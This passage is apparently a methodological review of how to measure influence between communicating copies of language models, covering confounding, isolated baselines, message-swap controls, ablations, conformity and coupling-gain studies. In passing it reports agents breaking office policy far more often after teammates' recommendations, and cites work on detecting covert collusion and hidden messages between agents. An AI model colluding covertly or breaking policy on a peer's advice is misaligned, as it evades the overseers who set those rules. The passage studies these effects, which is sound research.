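Collecting more data does not remove false links caused by a shared input, and can make them more common. *A comparative study of the robustness of frequency-domain connectivity measures* (2017) simulated two signals that shared an input but had no direct connection. When the analysis included the input, false links were no more common than between independent signals. When the analysis left it out, two of the measures tested produced false links more often as the recordings grew longer, because the correlation caused by the input became easier to detect. A very small p-value from a huge log of agents' messages therefore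 does not rule out a common cause that the analysis omitted.

Recording the common cause may still not be enough to account for the dependence it creates. *Common solar wind drivers behind magnetic storm-magnetospheric substorm dependency* (2018) examines two kinds of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field that share a driver. It gives an example in which two variables remain dependent if the analyst conditions only on the driver, or only on the second variable's past. Copies whose contexts contain earlier outputs can have the same problem, since an old piece of news may affect them directly and also through what they wrote about it.

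The more features of a context an analyst conditions on, the less often any combination of them repeats. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and a real context may contain thousands of tokens. If every context occurs only once, an estimate based on observed frequencies is always zero, even if B copies A every time. If every context occurs twice, two isolated copies that answer yes or no with equal probability will appear to share 0.25 bits on average, because their answers often vary together by chance. Schreiber warned that conditioning on many variables causes "immense numerical problems". Grouping similar contexts gives more observations for each group, but differences within a group can again act as an unrecorded common cause.

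Conditioning on the wrong variable can also hide real influence. Suppose A answers yes or no with equal probability, a message passes the answer to B, and B follows it 90% of the time. The two answers share 0.53 bits of information, but they share none once the analyst conditions on the message. James and colleagues describe the same result for any chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y.

Some variables are both a common cause of the copies' outputs and a channel through which the copies influence each other. In the guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten copies never see each other's numbers, but all of them learn whether their total was too high or too low. This feedback makes them adjust in the same direction. It also depends on every copy's guess, so each copy influences the others through it. Conditioning on the feedback therefore removes that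 influence along with the effect of the shared cue.

As James and colleagues point out, conditioning on a variable can increase the information that two processes share, rather than simply subtracting the variable's effect. Suppose two isolated copies answer yes or no at random, and a monitoring system keeps only the cases in which they disagree. In those cases A's answer always reveals B's, so conditioning on disagreement raises the mutual information from zero to 1 bit. Conditioning on something fixed before either copy answered, such as the prompt, is therefore safer than conditioning on anything their answers may have affected.

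### When strong preferences hide influence

A strong shared preference can also make real influence hard to detect. Suppose a message adds 1 to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of a copy giving a certain answer. If the probability of that answer is 50% without the message, it rises to 73%, but if it is 98%, it rises only to 99.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 66 runs with the message and 66 without it in the first case, and about 1,350 of each in the second.

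Mutual information has a similar upper limit, because two answers cannot share more bits than either contains. Suppose B copies A's answer every time, but A answers yes in 98% of runs. The mutual information is only 0.14 bits, less than half of the 0.32 bits that two isolated copies shared in the first example. Ranking the pairs by mutual information would therefore place the isolated pair above the pair in which B always copies A.

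Schreiber simulated a chain of sites in which each site's next value depended on its own value and its neighbour's. When the neighbour's value had a weight of about 0.82, the sites settled at fixed values, and both mutual information and transfer entropy were zero. Schreiber considers this correct, since no new information passes along the chain. But the rule still calculates each value mostly from the neighbour's, so zero transfer entropy does not mean that the sites have stopped depending on one another. Similarly, copies that have all agreed and stopped revising their answers will show almost no transfer entropy, even if they reached agreement by exchanging messages.

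Differences in starting diversity can also distort comparisons between tasks. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, when GPT-4o agents did not communicate, their answers changed more from round to round for images (a score of 0.268) than for text (0.208). Communication reduced the score by 0.044 for images and 0.038 for text, so the absolute effect was larger for images, but the proportional effect was slightly smaller.

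Researchers can leave more room for agreement to rise by choosing questions on which isolated copies often disagree, as Batra and colleagues did for their 12-round comparison. If they select questions by the copies' first answers, they need to select the isolated groups in the same way, or they may mistake the rise in agreement caused by selection for an effect of communication. Researchers can also measure the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. In other experiments, Batra and colleagues compared the log probability of a peer's answer with that of the copy's previous answer. Such a measure can detect a message's effect even when the copy's most likely answer stays the same.

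## Baselines built from copies that cannot communicate

Researchers who run their own agents can run the same copies again without communication and calculate the same measure, instead of estimating the effect of a shared cause from recorded data. The result is the isolated baseline. If the value for communicating copies reliably differs from this baseline, communication changed something. How much of that change is influence depends on what else changed when the researchers removed the messages.

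### The procedure

1. Fix the exact model version, the instructions, the tools, the task items, the number of agents, the number of turns and the sampling settings.
2. Run many groups whose members can communicate and many whose members cannot, over the same period in case the provider changes something.
3. In the isolated groups, remove only the communication. Each copy still takes the same number of turns on the same items.
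4. Calculate the same measure for both kinds of group.
5. Report the difference or the ratio, with an interval obtained by resampling whole groups.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design with 13 models. Agents chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in one "world" saw nobody else's choices. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, agents took turns and saw how often earlier agents in the same world had recommended each song. The researchers measured how much a song's share of recommendations differed between worlds.

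The experiment had only one isolated world, so it was split at random into two groups of 720, and the split was repeated 1,000 times. The equal sizes matter because shares vary more by chance in small groups. The isolated groups hardly differed from each other, while the worlds with visible counts differed more for every model.

Removing only the communication can take some care. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, the agents communicated through a shared store of entries that they also used as a tool. Deleting the store would have removed the tool too, so the researchers gave each agent a private store with an identical interface. The number of worlds in which the agents jointly succeeded fell to 0 out of 50, from 49 in one implementation and 47 in the other.

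Both kinds of group should also receive the same information about their partners. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models that were told they were playing against copies of themselves. In most kinds of two-player game, several models coordinated better than standard game theory predicts, without exchanging messages. If only the communicating copies are told that their partners are identical, that information may account for part of the difference between the groups.

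Researchers should set limits on text length in advance. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, advises against matching runs by token count afterwards, because messages may change how much an agent writes.

Outputs from the same group are not independent observations. Thirty groups of five agents produce 1,500 outputs over ten rounds, but if every pair of outputs within a group has a correlation of 0.5, they determine the average only about as precisely as 59 independent outputs would. A bootstrap over groups accounts for this by drawing 30 groups at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) resampled whole pairs of players this way in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. When many runs use the same few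 tasks, researchers should resample the tasks together with all their runs, as Zhu did for 960 sets of runs on 48 pairs of tasks.

Comparing two set-ups that should perform equally well shows how large a difference can arise by chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports one such comparison, in which a gap of 18 percentage points appeared in one batch of runs but not in a second. The pooled data were still compatible with gaps of up to about 15 points. In an experiment of that size, a five-point gain would be weak evidence that communication helped.

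### What each control removes

Researchers can replace a live partner's message in several ways. Each replacement rules out a different explanation for the effect of the message.

| What the copy receives instead | What the comparison with live messages rules out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Similarity that the shared weights, instructions and task produce without contact |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Effects of a longer prompt |
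| Only its own earlier output | Effects of rereading and reconsidering its own answer |
| A message from another run of the same task | Effects of what copies typically write in such messages |

Zhu used the first two controls. An agent in a simulated office could carry out an action directly, check whether it was allowed before carrying it out, or do nothing. Before choosing, the agent received a recommendation from its teammates, no message, or neutral text in the same format. In teams of four, it broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 1.0% with no message and 5.0% with the neutral text. The real message thus raised violations by about 20 points, of which about 4 also appeared with text that recommended nothing. In other tasks, the message contained a look-up route that the agent needed. Delivering that message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 points, so a result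 from one kind of task may not hold for another.

Filler text can itself affect behavior. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of copies play simple games for ten rounds and measured how often players switched between two actions. They then recalculated the players' probabilities with different text in place of the latest message. When they presented unrelated text as the partner's message, expected switching rose in all four models. For Granite 3.3 8B, switching was about 10 points lower with real messages than with this filler, but no lower than with no message. A researcher who used only the filler as a baseline would have wrongly concluded that the real messages reduced switching.

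The self-only control, in which models are asked again without seeing any other answers, matters because models often change their answers anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and selected those on which the copies disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers in the self-only control and 47% when they saw their peers' answers. Without the control, a reader might attribute all of the 47% to the peers rather than the 10-point increase. The self-only rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

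The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On another set of questions, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same request in every condition, which is to answer the same question again. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) includes a control turn in which the agent is asked to reconsider its estimate without seeing anyone else's.

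Hao and colleagues also tried to identify individual cases of conformity, counting those in which a copy kept its answer when asked again alone but switched to a peer's after seeing the peers' answers. This happened in 29.3% of the cases in which the copy had kept its answer. However, a copy that keeps its answer once may change it on another attempt, even without seeing its peers' answers. Since its peers have the same weights, it would often switch to an answer that one of them had already given. Asking each copy alone once more would show how much of the 29.3% could have arisen this way.

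A researcher can isolate a live partner's influence by replacing its messages with messages from another run of the same task and comparing the results. Research on humans uses pseudo-pairs in the same way. The substituted message has the model's usual style, arguments and most common answers, but it doesn't depend on what this partner wrote in this run. Suppose copies A and B choose among three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so they agree 54% of the time without communicating. If B adopts the answer in A's message half the time, agreement rises to 77%. If B instead receives a message from a copy in another run, it still adopts that answer half the time, but its agreement with A returns to 54%, so the 23-point difference is due to A's message.

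A substituted message can clash with the rest of the conversation. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) gives the example of a message from another round that refers to different prices and events. It recommends sampling alternative messages from the speaker at the same point in the interaction, so that they fit what has happened so far.

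Copies often write nearly the same message, so swapping messages changes very little. The comparison may then show no effect even if the message strongly affects its reader. For one of its tests, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore swaps messages only between questions with different answers. Lorè and colleagues found that a partner's latest message reduced expected switching in Qwen 2.5 7B by 12.9 points, while the player's own message, presented as the partner's, reduced it by 13.1 points. So the effect hardly depended on which copy had written the message.

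Some researchers write the peers' answers themselves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses scripted peers because live peers' answers would vary with their accuracy, random draws and speaking order. Scripts make it easier to measure the response to a particular message, but they cannot show what happens when that response affects the next message.

### BOUNDARY_SYNC and its choice of baseline

*BOUNDARY_SYNC*, a 2026 paper by Zewen Liu, uses several of these controls. In the main text experiment, five GPT-4o agents with different personas received a general instruction to assess gender stereotypes about occupations, but no passage to assess. In each of ten rounds, every agent assigned probabilities to five categories. From the fifth round on, each agent's prompt also contained its own earlier probabilities, the average of the other agents' probabilities, and an instruction on how to weight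 the two, typically 60% to its own and 40% to the others'.

The experiment measures how far an agent's new probabilities q are from its previous ones p, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p × log(p/m) + ½ Σ q × log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence is zero if p and q are identical. The reported ratio is the average divergence in one condition divided by the average for three isolated agents doing the text task. A ratio below 1 means the agents' answers moved less than those of the isolated agents.

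| Task | Agents | Condition | Ratio to isolated text agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | Messages | 0.803 |
| Text | 5 | No messages | 0.978 |
| Text | 5 | Irrelevant text | 1.082 |
| Text | 3 | Messages | 1.143 |
| Images | 3 | Messages | 1.056 |
| Images | 5 | Messages | 0.738 |

The ratio of 0.803 has a 95% interval of 0.740 to 0.873, while the interval for five agents without messages includes 1. In GPT-4o, irrelevant Wikipedia text of the same length did not reduce movement, so a longer prompt does not explain the effect. In Qwen3.7-Plus, irrelevant text reduced the ratio to 0.886 and real messages reduced it to 0.391, so prompt length may account for a small part of the effect in that model.

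These ratios are averages over all ten rounds, but the agents received no messages in the first four. If the agents moved as much in those four rounds as agents without messages did, the ratio for the other six would be about 0.70.

The image results depend on the choice of baseline. Three agents that discussed images had an average divergence of 0.224, compared with 0.268 for agents that assessed images without any messages. The ratio is 0.834, so communication made answers move about 17% less. Using isolated agents doing the text task as the baseline, with a divergence of 0.212, gives a ratio of 1.056, which suggests that communication made answers move slightly more. But this second comparison combines the effect of communication with the effect of switching from text to images.

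The measure also has a more basic weakness, because it tracks each agent's movement over time and not the similarity between agents. Three agents that repeat three different answers in every round would score zero, the lowest possible value, without becoming any more alike. In a subset of ten runs, *BOUNDARY_SYNC* also compared the agents' answers with each other and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 with messages and between 0.55 and 0.81 without them. This is better evidence that the agents converged, though it doesn't show why.

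One reason for doubt is that the messages contained the agent's own earlier probabilities. In communicating groups, the measure compares an agent's new answer with a blend of its own and the others' previous answers, and the prompt quotes this blend. An agent that repeats the numbers in its prompt will therefore score close to zero. A self-only control would give the agent its own probabilities and the weighting instruction, but no information from the others. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* has no such control and describes its estimates as an upper bound on the social effect. The results may also partly reflect how well the agents follow instructions, since they were told to give weight to the others' answers.

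The headline ratio of 0.803 also compares five communicating agents with three isolated ones. When both groups have five agents, the ratio is 0.816, so the mismatch barely affects this result. But when both have three, the ratio is 1.143. The paper suggests that an average of two other agents is a weaker signal than an average of four. That could explain a smaller reduction but does not readily explain an increase. The three-agent figure has no confidence interval, so the direction of the effect in small groups is uncertain.

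### Switching off a suspected cause

An ablation removes one component of a system and repeats the measurement. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) used ablation on a simulation in which a program generated the agents' probabilities without a language model. The score was the distance of these probabilities from equal weights across categories, divided by the same distance for isolated text agents. It averaged 0.84 for communicating agents with text and 1.40 for those with images, so communication seemed to amplify the agents' leanings when images were present.

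In every image condition, a module in the program added noise and a shift to the probabilities. When Liu switched it off, the average score for images fell from 1.40 to 0.87, and the text results did not change. Isolated image agents scored 1.48 to 1.55 with the module and 0.95 to 1.03 without it, so the inflation did not require communication. Dividing each communicating image condition by its isolated counterpart gives an average of about 0.92 with the module on and 0.88 with it off. A matched baseline would have shown from the start that communication slightly lowered the score.

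The same problem affects a later test with a real model, GPT-4o-mini. Liu reports a ratio of 1.72 for communicating agents with images and 1.02 with text, and interprets the difference as a real effect of images on coupling. The baseline was again isolated agents doing the text task. Images may lead GPT-4o-mini to give less even probabilities whether or not the agents communicate. Adding a group of isolated agents doing the image task would test this.

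Some of the apparent effect of communication may also come from arithmetic. At every third step, the program replaced each agent's probabilities with a mixture of 70% its own and 30% the group average. This averaging leaves identical sets of probabilities unchanged but tends to make differing sets more even, which lowers the score whether or not any model reads anything. This fits the results for DeepSeek-Chat, whose ratio was 0.998 when all agents had the same persona and 0.880 when they had different ones. Applying the same averaging to the outputs of isolated agents would show how much of the reduction it explains.

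Researchers can also remove parts of the prompt that might produce the result under study. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 copies of a model in discussions of 100 invented policies, such as a requirement to return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of the copies a private objection to the policy. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these copies made neutral or supportive statements in public. But their prompts also described the policy as popular and told them to try to fit in. Without either part, the range was 52% to 92%. The rate fell from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

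YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction. The ablation shows that the two instructions are not necessary for it, but the copies read the group's conversation in every condition. A copy with a private objection might write a polite, balanced comment in any meeting, and the scoring counts neutral comments as conformity. A better baseline would be to ask each copy for a public statement without showing it the others'. The transcripts contain a few such statements, because the first speaker in each discussion had nothing to read. If first speakers conformed as often as later ones, interaction would explain little of the result.

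### When histories diverge

After the first exchange, the contexts of communicating and isolated copies differ in more than the messages. A copy that changes its answer in round two reads its own new answer in round three, while its isolated counterpart reads its old one. A comparison in round ten therefore includes both the effect of the latest message and the indirect effects of all the earlier ones.

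Let Y(m, h) be the average outcome with current message m and history h. Let h1 be the history from a communicating run, h0 the history from an isolated run, and 0 the absence of a message. Then

Y(m, h1) − Y(0, h0) = [Y(m, h1) − Y(0, h1)] + [Y(0, h1) − Y(0, h0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the current message, and the second is the effect of the different history. Comparing communicating groups with isolated ones gives only their sum.

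Messages can have a much larger effect through the history than through the latest message alone. For Granite 3.3 8B, Lorè and colleagues found 73.5 points less switching in games with messages than in games without them. But when they took decisions from the games with messages and deleted only the latest message, expected switching hardly changed. The first figure counts actual switches and the second uses the model's probabilities, so they are not exactly comparable, but most of Granite's effect still seems to have come through the history.

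That history includes the messages a player wrote as well as those it received. Stating a plan may make a copy more likely to follow it, even if nobody reads the plan. In a stricter baseline, isolated copies would write messages that the experimenter never delivers.

In other experiments, history seems to matter less. A variant of *BOUNDARY_SYNC* with ten runs and ten answer categories alternated rounds with and without information from the other agents in the prompt. The effect largely disappeared as soon as this information was removed, with average divergence rising from 0.046 in rounds with it to 0.116 in rounds without it, close to the value of about 0.12 for groups that never communicated.

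Researchers can separate the two parts by saving a run and branching from it. Zhu generated the teammates' work once, saved it, and then showed the last agent either the real message, the neutral text or nothing, so the agent's context up to that point was the same in all three conditions. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a similar method for a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. The researchers save each game at the start of every in-game day and replay that day with one player's language changed. They also replay each day twice without changes to measure how much the model's responses vary by chance.

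A branch that covers only one decision does not measure effects that build up over many rounds. A designer deciding whether agents should talk throughout a ten-round task needs the total effect, including how talking changes the history that later decisions depend on.

### Does influence add to similarity?

Subtracting the isolated baseline gives a comparable measure of influence only if influence adds the same amount whatever the initial similarity. This often fails. Suppose two isolated copies agree with probability I. When they communicate, one adopts the other's answer with probability c and otherwise answers as it would alone. They now agree with probability

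C = c + (1 − c) × I,

so the difference C − I equals c × (1 − I). The table shows the results when c is always 0.5.

| Agreement in isolation | Agreement with messages | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

The tendency to copy is the same in each row, but the difference and the ratio both make influence look much weaker when copies already agree. Under this simple model, (C − I) / (1 − I), the share of the remaining disagreement that communication removes, equals c in every row. In the 12-round experiment by Batra and colleagues, communication raised the share of unanimous groups from about 36% to between 94% and 99%. If communication never prevented a group from agreeing, it produced unanimity in about 91% to 98% of the groups that would not have reached it without communication.

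This correction assumes that a copy is equally likely to adopt any answer. If copies mainly adopt answers they were already inclined towards, influence depends on similarity, and no single value of c describes it.

Even the effects of different parts of one message do not always add up. Batra and colleagues showed copies a peer's answer alone, its reasoning alone, or both, and measured how much each changed the log-odds of the peer's answer against the copy's own. The two separate effects added up to the effect of the full message for Qwen3.5-9B, but their sum was 0.69 below it for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 above it for Gemma-4-E4B. Researchers who compare influence across tasks should therefore report the isolated and communicating values for each task as well as the difference. Where possible, they should compare tasks on which isolated copies agree about equally often.

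## Changing a message to measure its effect

If an experimenter changes one message in a copy's context and keeps everything else the same, any consistent change in its answers must come from that message. Let W stand for the weights, r for the rest of copy B's context, and m and m′ for two messages. The effect on B's average answer is

effect = E(yB | W, r, m) − E(yB | W, r, m′).

The shared causes, W and r, are the same in both terms, so they cannot by themselves make the terms differ, though they do affect how readily B responds to a message. In a log, A's message and B's answer may match because the same weights produced both. Here the experimenter chooses the message, which rules out that explanation.

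Suppose an experimenter shows B a number and then asks it for a random number. If B answers 7 in 80% of runs whether it saw 7 or 3, the message has no effect, however often B agrees with other copies. If B answers 7 in 80% of runs after seeing 7 but in 50% after seeing 3, the effect is 30 percentage points.

### The coupling gain

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, applies this idea to opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter shows an agent a neighbour's opinion v, records the agent's updated opinion u, repeats this for values of v across the scale, and fits the line

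u = a + γ·v.

The slope γ is the coupling gain. It is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it fully adopts the neighbour's opinion. When the neighbour's opinion rises from 20 to 70, an agent with a gain of 0.43 raises its own by 21.5 points, and an agent with a gain of 0.15 raises its own by 7.5. An agent that answers 30 whatever its neighbour's opinion is has a gain of 0, even if every other copy also answers 30.

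DeepSeek V4 Pro had a gain of 0.43, Qwen3.7-Max 0.28, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.25, GPT-5.5 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.15. Each figure comes from 20 repetitions, and each 95% interval is less than 0.025 wide. A separate control gave 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.11 for Claude, both outside these intervals, so the gain varies more between set-ups than within one. The gap between these two models is large in both set-ups.

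The gain measures how an agent would respond to a different opinion, not how much its neighbours affected it in a particular run. At a gain of 0.43, neighbours whose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points produce a standard deviation of 8.6 points in the agent's answers. Copies whose opinions have a standard deviation of only 2 points produce less than 1 point. Copies that already agree may have little visible influence on one another, even if each would readily follow a neighbour that disagreed.

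### Does the effect need a speaker?

In the control, Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number. DeepSeek's gain was 0.50 with the number and 0.47 with a neighbour, while Claude's was 0.09 with the number and 0.11 with a neighbour. Yang concludes that the gain measures how strongly an agent responds to evidence in general, not to other agents in particular.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) reached a similar conclusion with six small open models and seven sets of questions. After a model had answered a question, they inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. They varied only who appeared to be speaking.

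| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Only a request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, named peers in conversation | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer, panel of experts | 79.4% |

A benchmark that compared only the expert panel with the request to double-check would show a difference of 69 points, which researchers might attribute to social conformity. But about 56 of those points also appear without a speaker. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options from two of the models, the rate with the panel was only 2.1 points higher than the rate without a speaker.

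The apparent quality of the evidence mattered more than whether a person seemed to be speaking. A retrieved reference changed 80.4% of correct answers, about as many as the expert panel. In a separate test on two models, describing the lines as an unrelated random string reduced the rate of changed answers from 97% to 52%. Naming an answer option that did not exist changed only 15.2% of answers, so the effect was not simply a response to any repeated letter.

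These results count against explaining the change as deference to a group, though agents' messages may still have some influence. If a web page would have influenced a copy just as much, removing the names from agents' messages will not make the agents independent. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a design that could reveal a more social effect. Its prompts describe past discussions in which peers endorsed one speaker, and it examines whether a second speaker gains influence by wearing a shirt of the same colour as the first speaker's. Shirt colour has no bearing on the question, so any gain would be hard to explain as a response to evidence.

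The size of the effect also depends on how much information the model already has about the topic. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate. The number typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but when the quantity was invented, the model's estimate nearly equalled the number. This may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. A coupling gain measured on one topic may therefore be a poor estimate of the gain on another.

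### Comparing a group's final opinion with its first

Copies in a group may agree because they average their starting opinions, or because each moves towards an opinion that the weights already favour. Yang distinguishes these cases by starting groups at different average opinions. Each agent's next opinion is modelled as

x(t+1) = γ·(neighbours' average) + (1 − γ − η)·x(0) + η·p,

where x(0) is the agent's initial opinion, p is the opinion the model gives when asked alone, and η is the strength of the pull towards p. If every agent has the same total weight in its neighbours' averages, the group's mean follows the same equation. Let m0 be the initial mean and m* the value at which the mean settles. Then

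m* = γ·m* + (1 − γ − η)·m0 + η·p,

which gives

m* = (1 − κ)·m0 + κ·p, with κ = η / (1 − γ).

A regression of final means on initial means therefore has a slope of 1 − κ. If the slope is near 1, the group's mean stays close to its initial value, as it would under averaging. If the slope is near 0, the group ends near p wherever it started, so the model's prior determines the final mean. Yang also reports the bias, the final mean minus the initial mean, which equals κ·(p − m0).

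Neither a slope of 1 nor a slope near 0 is conclusive on its own. Agents that ignore one another and never change their opinions also produce a slope of 1, so a researcher has to check that the agents' opinions have moved closer together. A slope near 0 doesn't show that the messages had no effect. With η = 0.3, κ is 0.3 for isolated agents but 0.75 for agents with γ = 0.6, because each agent passes on its own movement towards p. Yang calls these outcomes artifacts of the model, but communication can strengthen them, and running the same agents in isolation would show by how much.

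For the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude agents had a slope of −0.07. Their opinions averaged about 48 at the start, and Claude's opinion when asked alone was about 2. The formula with κ = 1 predicts a bias of −46, and the measured value was −46.2. The bias was −46.1 for GPT-5.5 and −18.4 for DeepSeek, but only −0.2 for Gemini, whose groups kept their initial mean. On four claims that are more debatable, such as those about remote work and nuclear power, no model's bias exceeded 1.5 points.

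The flat-earth result may be flawed because the model's own opinion is almost at the bottom of the scale, where answers could pile up simply because they cannot go lower. Yang therefore used facts with answers away from the ends of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water. A group that starts at 15 has to rise to reach the model's answer, and a group that starts at 90 has to fall. The table shows the slope for each fact, with the model's own answer in brackets.

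| Model | Water on Earth's surface (71) | Water in the body (60) | Oxygen in air (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups ended at the answer the model gives when asked alone, wherever they started, and the limits of the scale cannot explain this. Gemini groups stayed near their starting values, even though the model gives a different answer when asked alone. Each slope is estimated from only three repetitions, and the intermediate slopes are uncertain. For example, GPT-5.5's slope of 0.72 has a standard deviation of 0.36.

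### What the test changes about an earlier study

Yang used this test to re-examine a well-known simulation from *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Chuang and colleagues gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and starting opinions from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and stated its opinion. Averaged over 15 topics, opinions ended at −1.33 when the claim they discussed was false and 0.52 when it was true. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the agents converged on the truth because of a bias in the model.

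Yang argues that this conclusion combines two mechanisms: groups average their opinions on debatable claims, and with only some models, they follow the model's prior on settled facts. Yang tested other models and partly different claims, so the results limit how far the earlier conclusion generalises but don't show that it was wrong for GPT-3.5. Chuang and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that all 15 of their topics had known answers. In their control, agents questioned repeatedly without interacting also tended to move towards the truth, which had already suggested that much of the movement did not require influence.

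Their other runs hint at a difference between wordings. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, the group ended at −1.3, so the starting opinion had little effect. When all ten began by strongly denying that warming is real, the group moved only from −2 to −1.2. A single slope for the topic would hide this difference.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) gives further evidence for the role of a model's prior. Three copies of a model discussed medical diagnoses for five rounds, and each saw one other copy's previous answer. If the copies simply averaged their opinions, no copy's confidence in a diagnosis could rise above the highest initial value, but in some discussions it did. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a hidden opinion to the averaging model, which pulls each copy towards that opinion in every round. When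 fitted to some runs and tested on others, the extended model explained 44% of the variation in the copies' changes for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 5% without the hidden opinion. Adding the hidden opinion did not improve predictions on average for Qwen3-32B and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

Confidence can also rise because the copies combine different evidence. Two doctors who each think a diagnosis is 60% likely, based on different symptoms, may reasonably become more confident after talking. Asking each copy to reconsider alone would help separate this effect from the influence of a prior.

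### From one neighbour to a group

One could use the coupling gain to predict which groups will reach agreement. Yang tested this with groups of six agents that wrote to each other in ordinary language. Yang also measured how far each model's stance moved when it read the views of a group that disagreed with it.

| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Pull of a written group | Final spread of opinions |
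|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |

The gain from one neighbour ranked the groups in the wrong order. The two models with the lowest gains nearly reached consensus, while the other three stayed far apart. The pull of a written group correctly separated those two models from the other three. Across 16 models, including 11 with open weights, a stronger pull went with a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70, 95% interval −0.87 to −0.48).

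The two measures differ in both the number of neighbours and the form of their opinions. Yang also tested a single neighbour that wrote an argument instead of giving a number. The gain rose to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and fell to 0.27 for DeepSeek, which puts these two models in the right order. Part of the reversal may therefore come from the difference between numbers and prose.

The effect of one more correct peer depends on how many others are already correct. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o copies saw answers from four peers, and the experimenters controlled how many were correct. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The first correct peer added about 8 percentage points, and the second added about 47.

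The evidence for the group measure is promising but limited. A correlation of −0.70 accounts for about half of the variation between models, and Mixtral 8x22B stayed divided despite a strong pull. With only five models, a random guess at which two would converge has a one in ten chance of being right. The measure also closely resembles the outcome, since both involve agents changing their stance after reading a group's views, so it may work mainly as a short version of the full experiment. The groups had six to ten members and talked for four rounds. Larger groups and longer conversations may behave differently.

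### Replacing messages that people cannot read

Copies can also exchange information without writing text. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Some systems pass one agent's cache directly to another, which is easiest if both have the same weights. Developers have credited these systems' gains to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. People can't read a cache, but experimenters can replace it to measure its effect.

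Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compared a receiver's accuracy with the sender's real message, no message and a message the sender had produced for another question. The total effect divides into two parts:

(real − none) = (other question − none) + (real − other question).

The last term is the value of content about the current question. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, a message about another question reduced accuracy by 6.17 points, and content about the current question added 5.17, so the total change was only −1.00 points. On competition problems, a message about another question raised accuracy by 8.33 points, and content about the current question added 6.67, for a total gain of 15.00 points.

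Zhang and Emu also replaced the message with one that the receiver had generated for itself using a similar amount of computation. This control is particularly useful for copies because it shows whether a second copy adds anything the first could not have produced. On school mathematics, the receiver scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval for the difference included zero. The right content therefore helped, but there was no sign that it had to come from another agent. The competition results for this model come from one run of 60 problems, so their exact values are uncertain.

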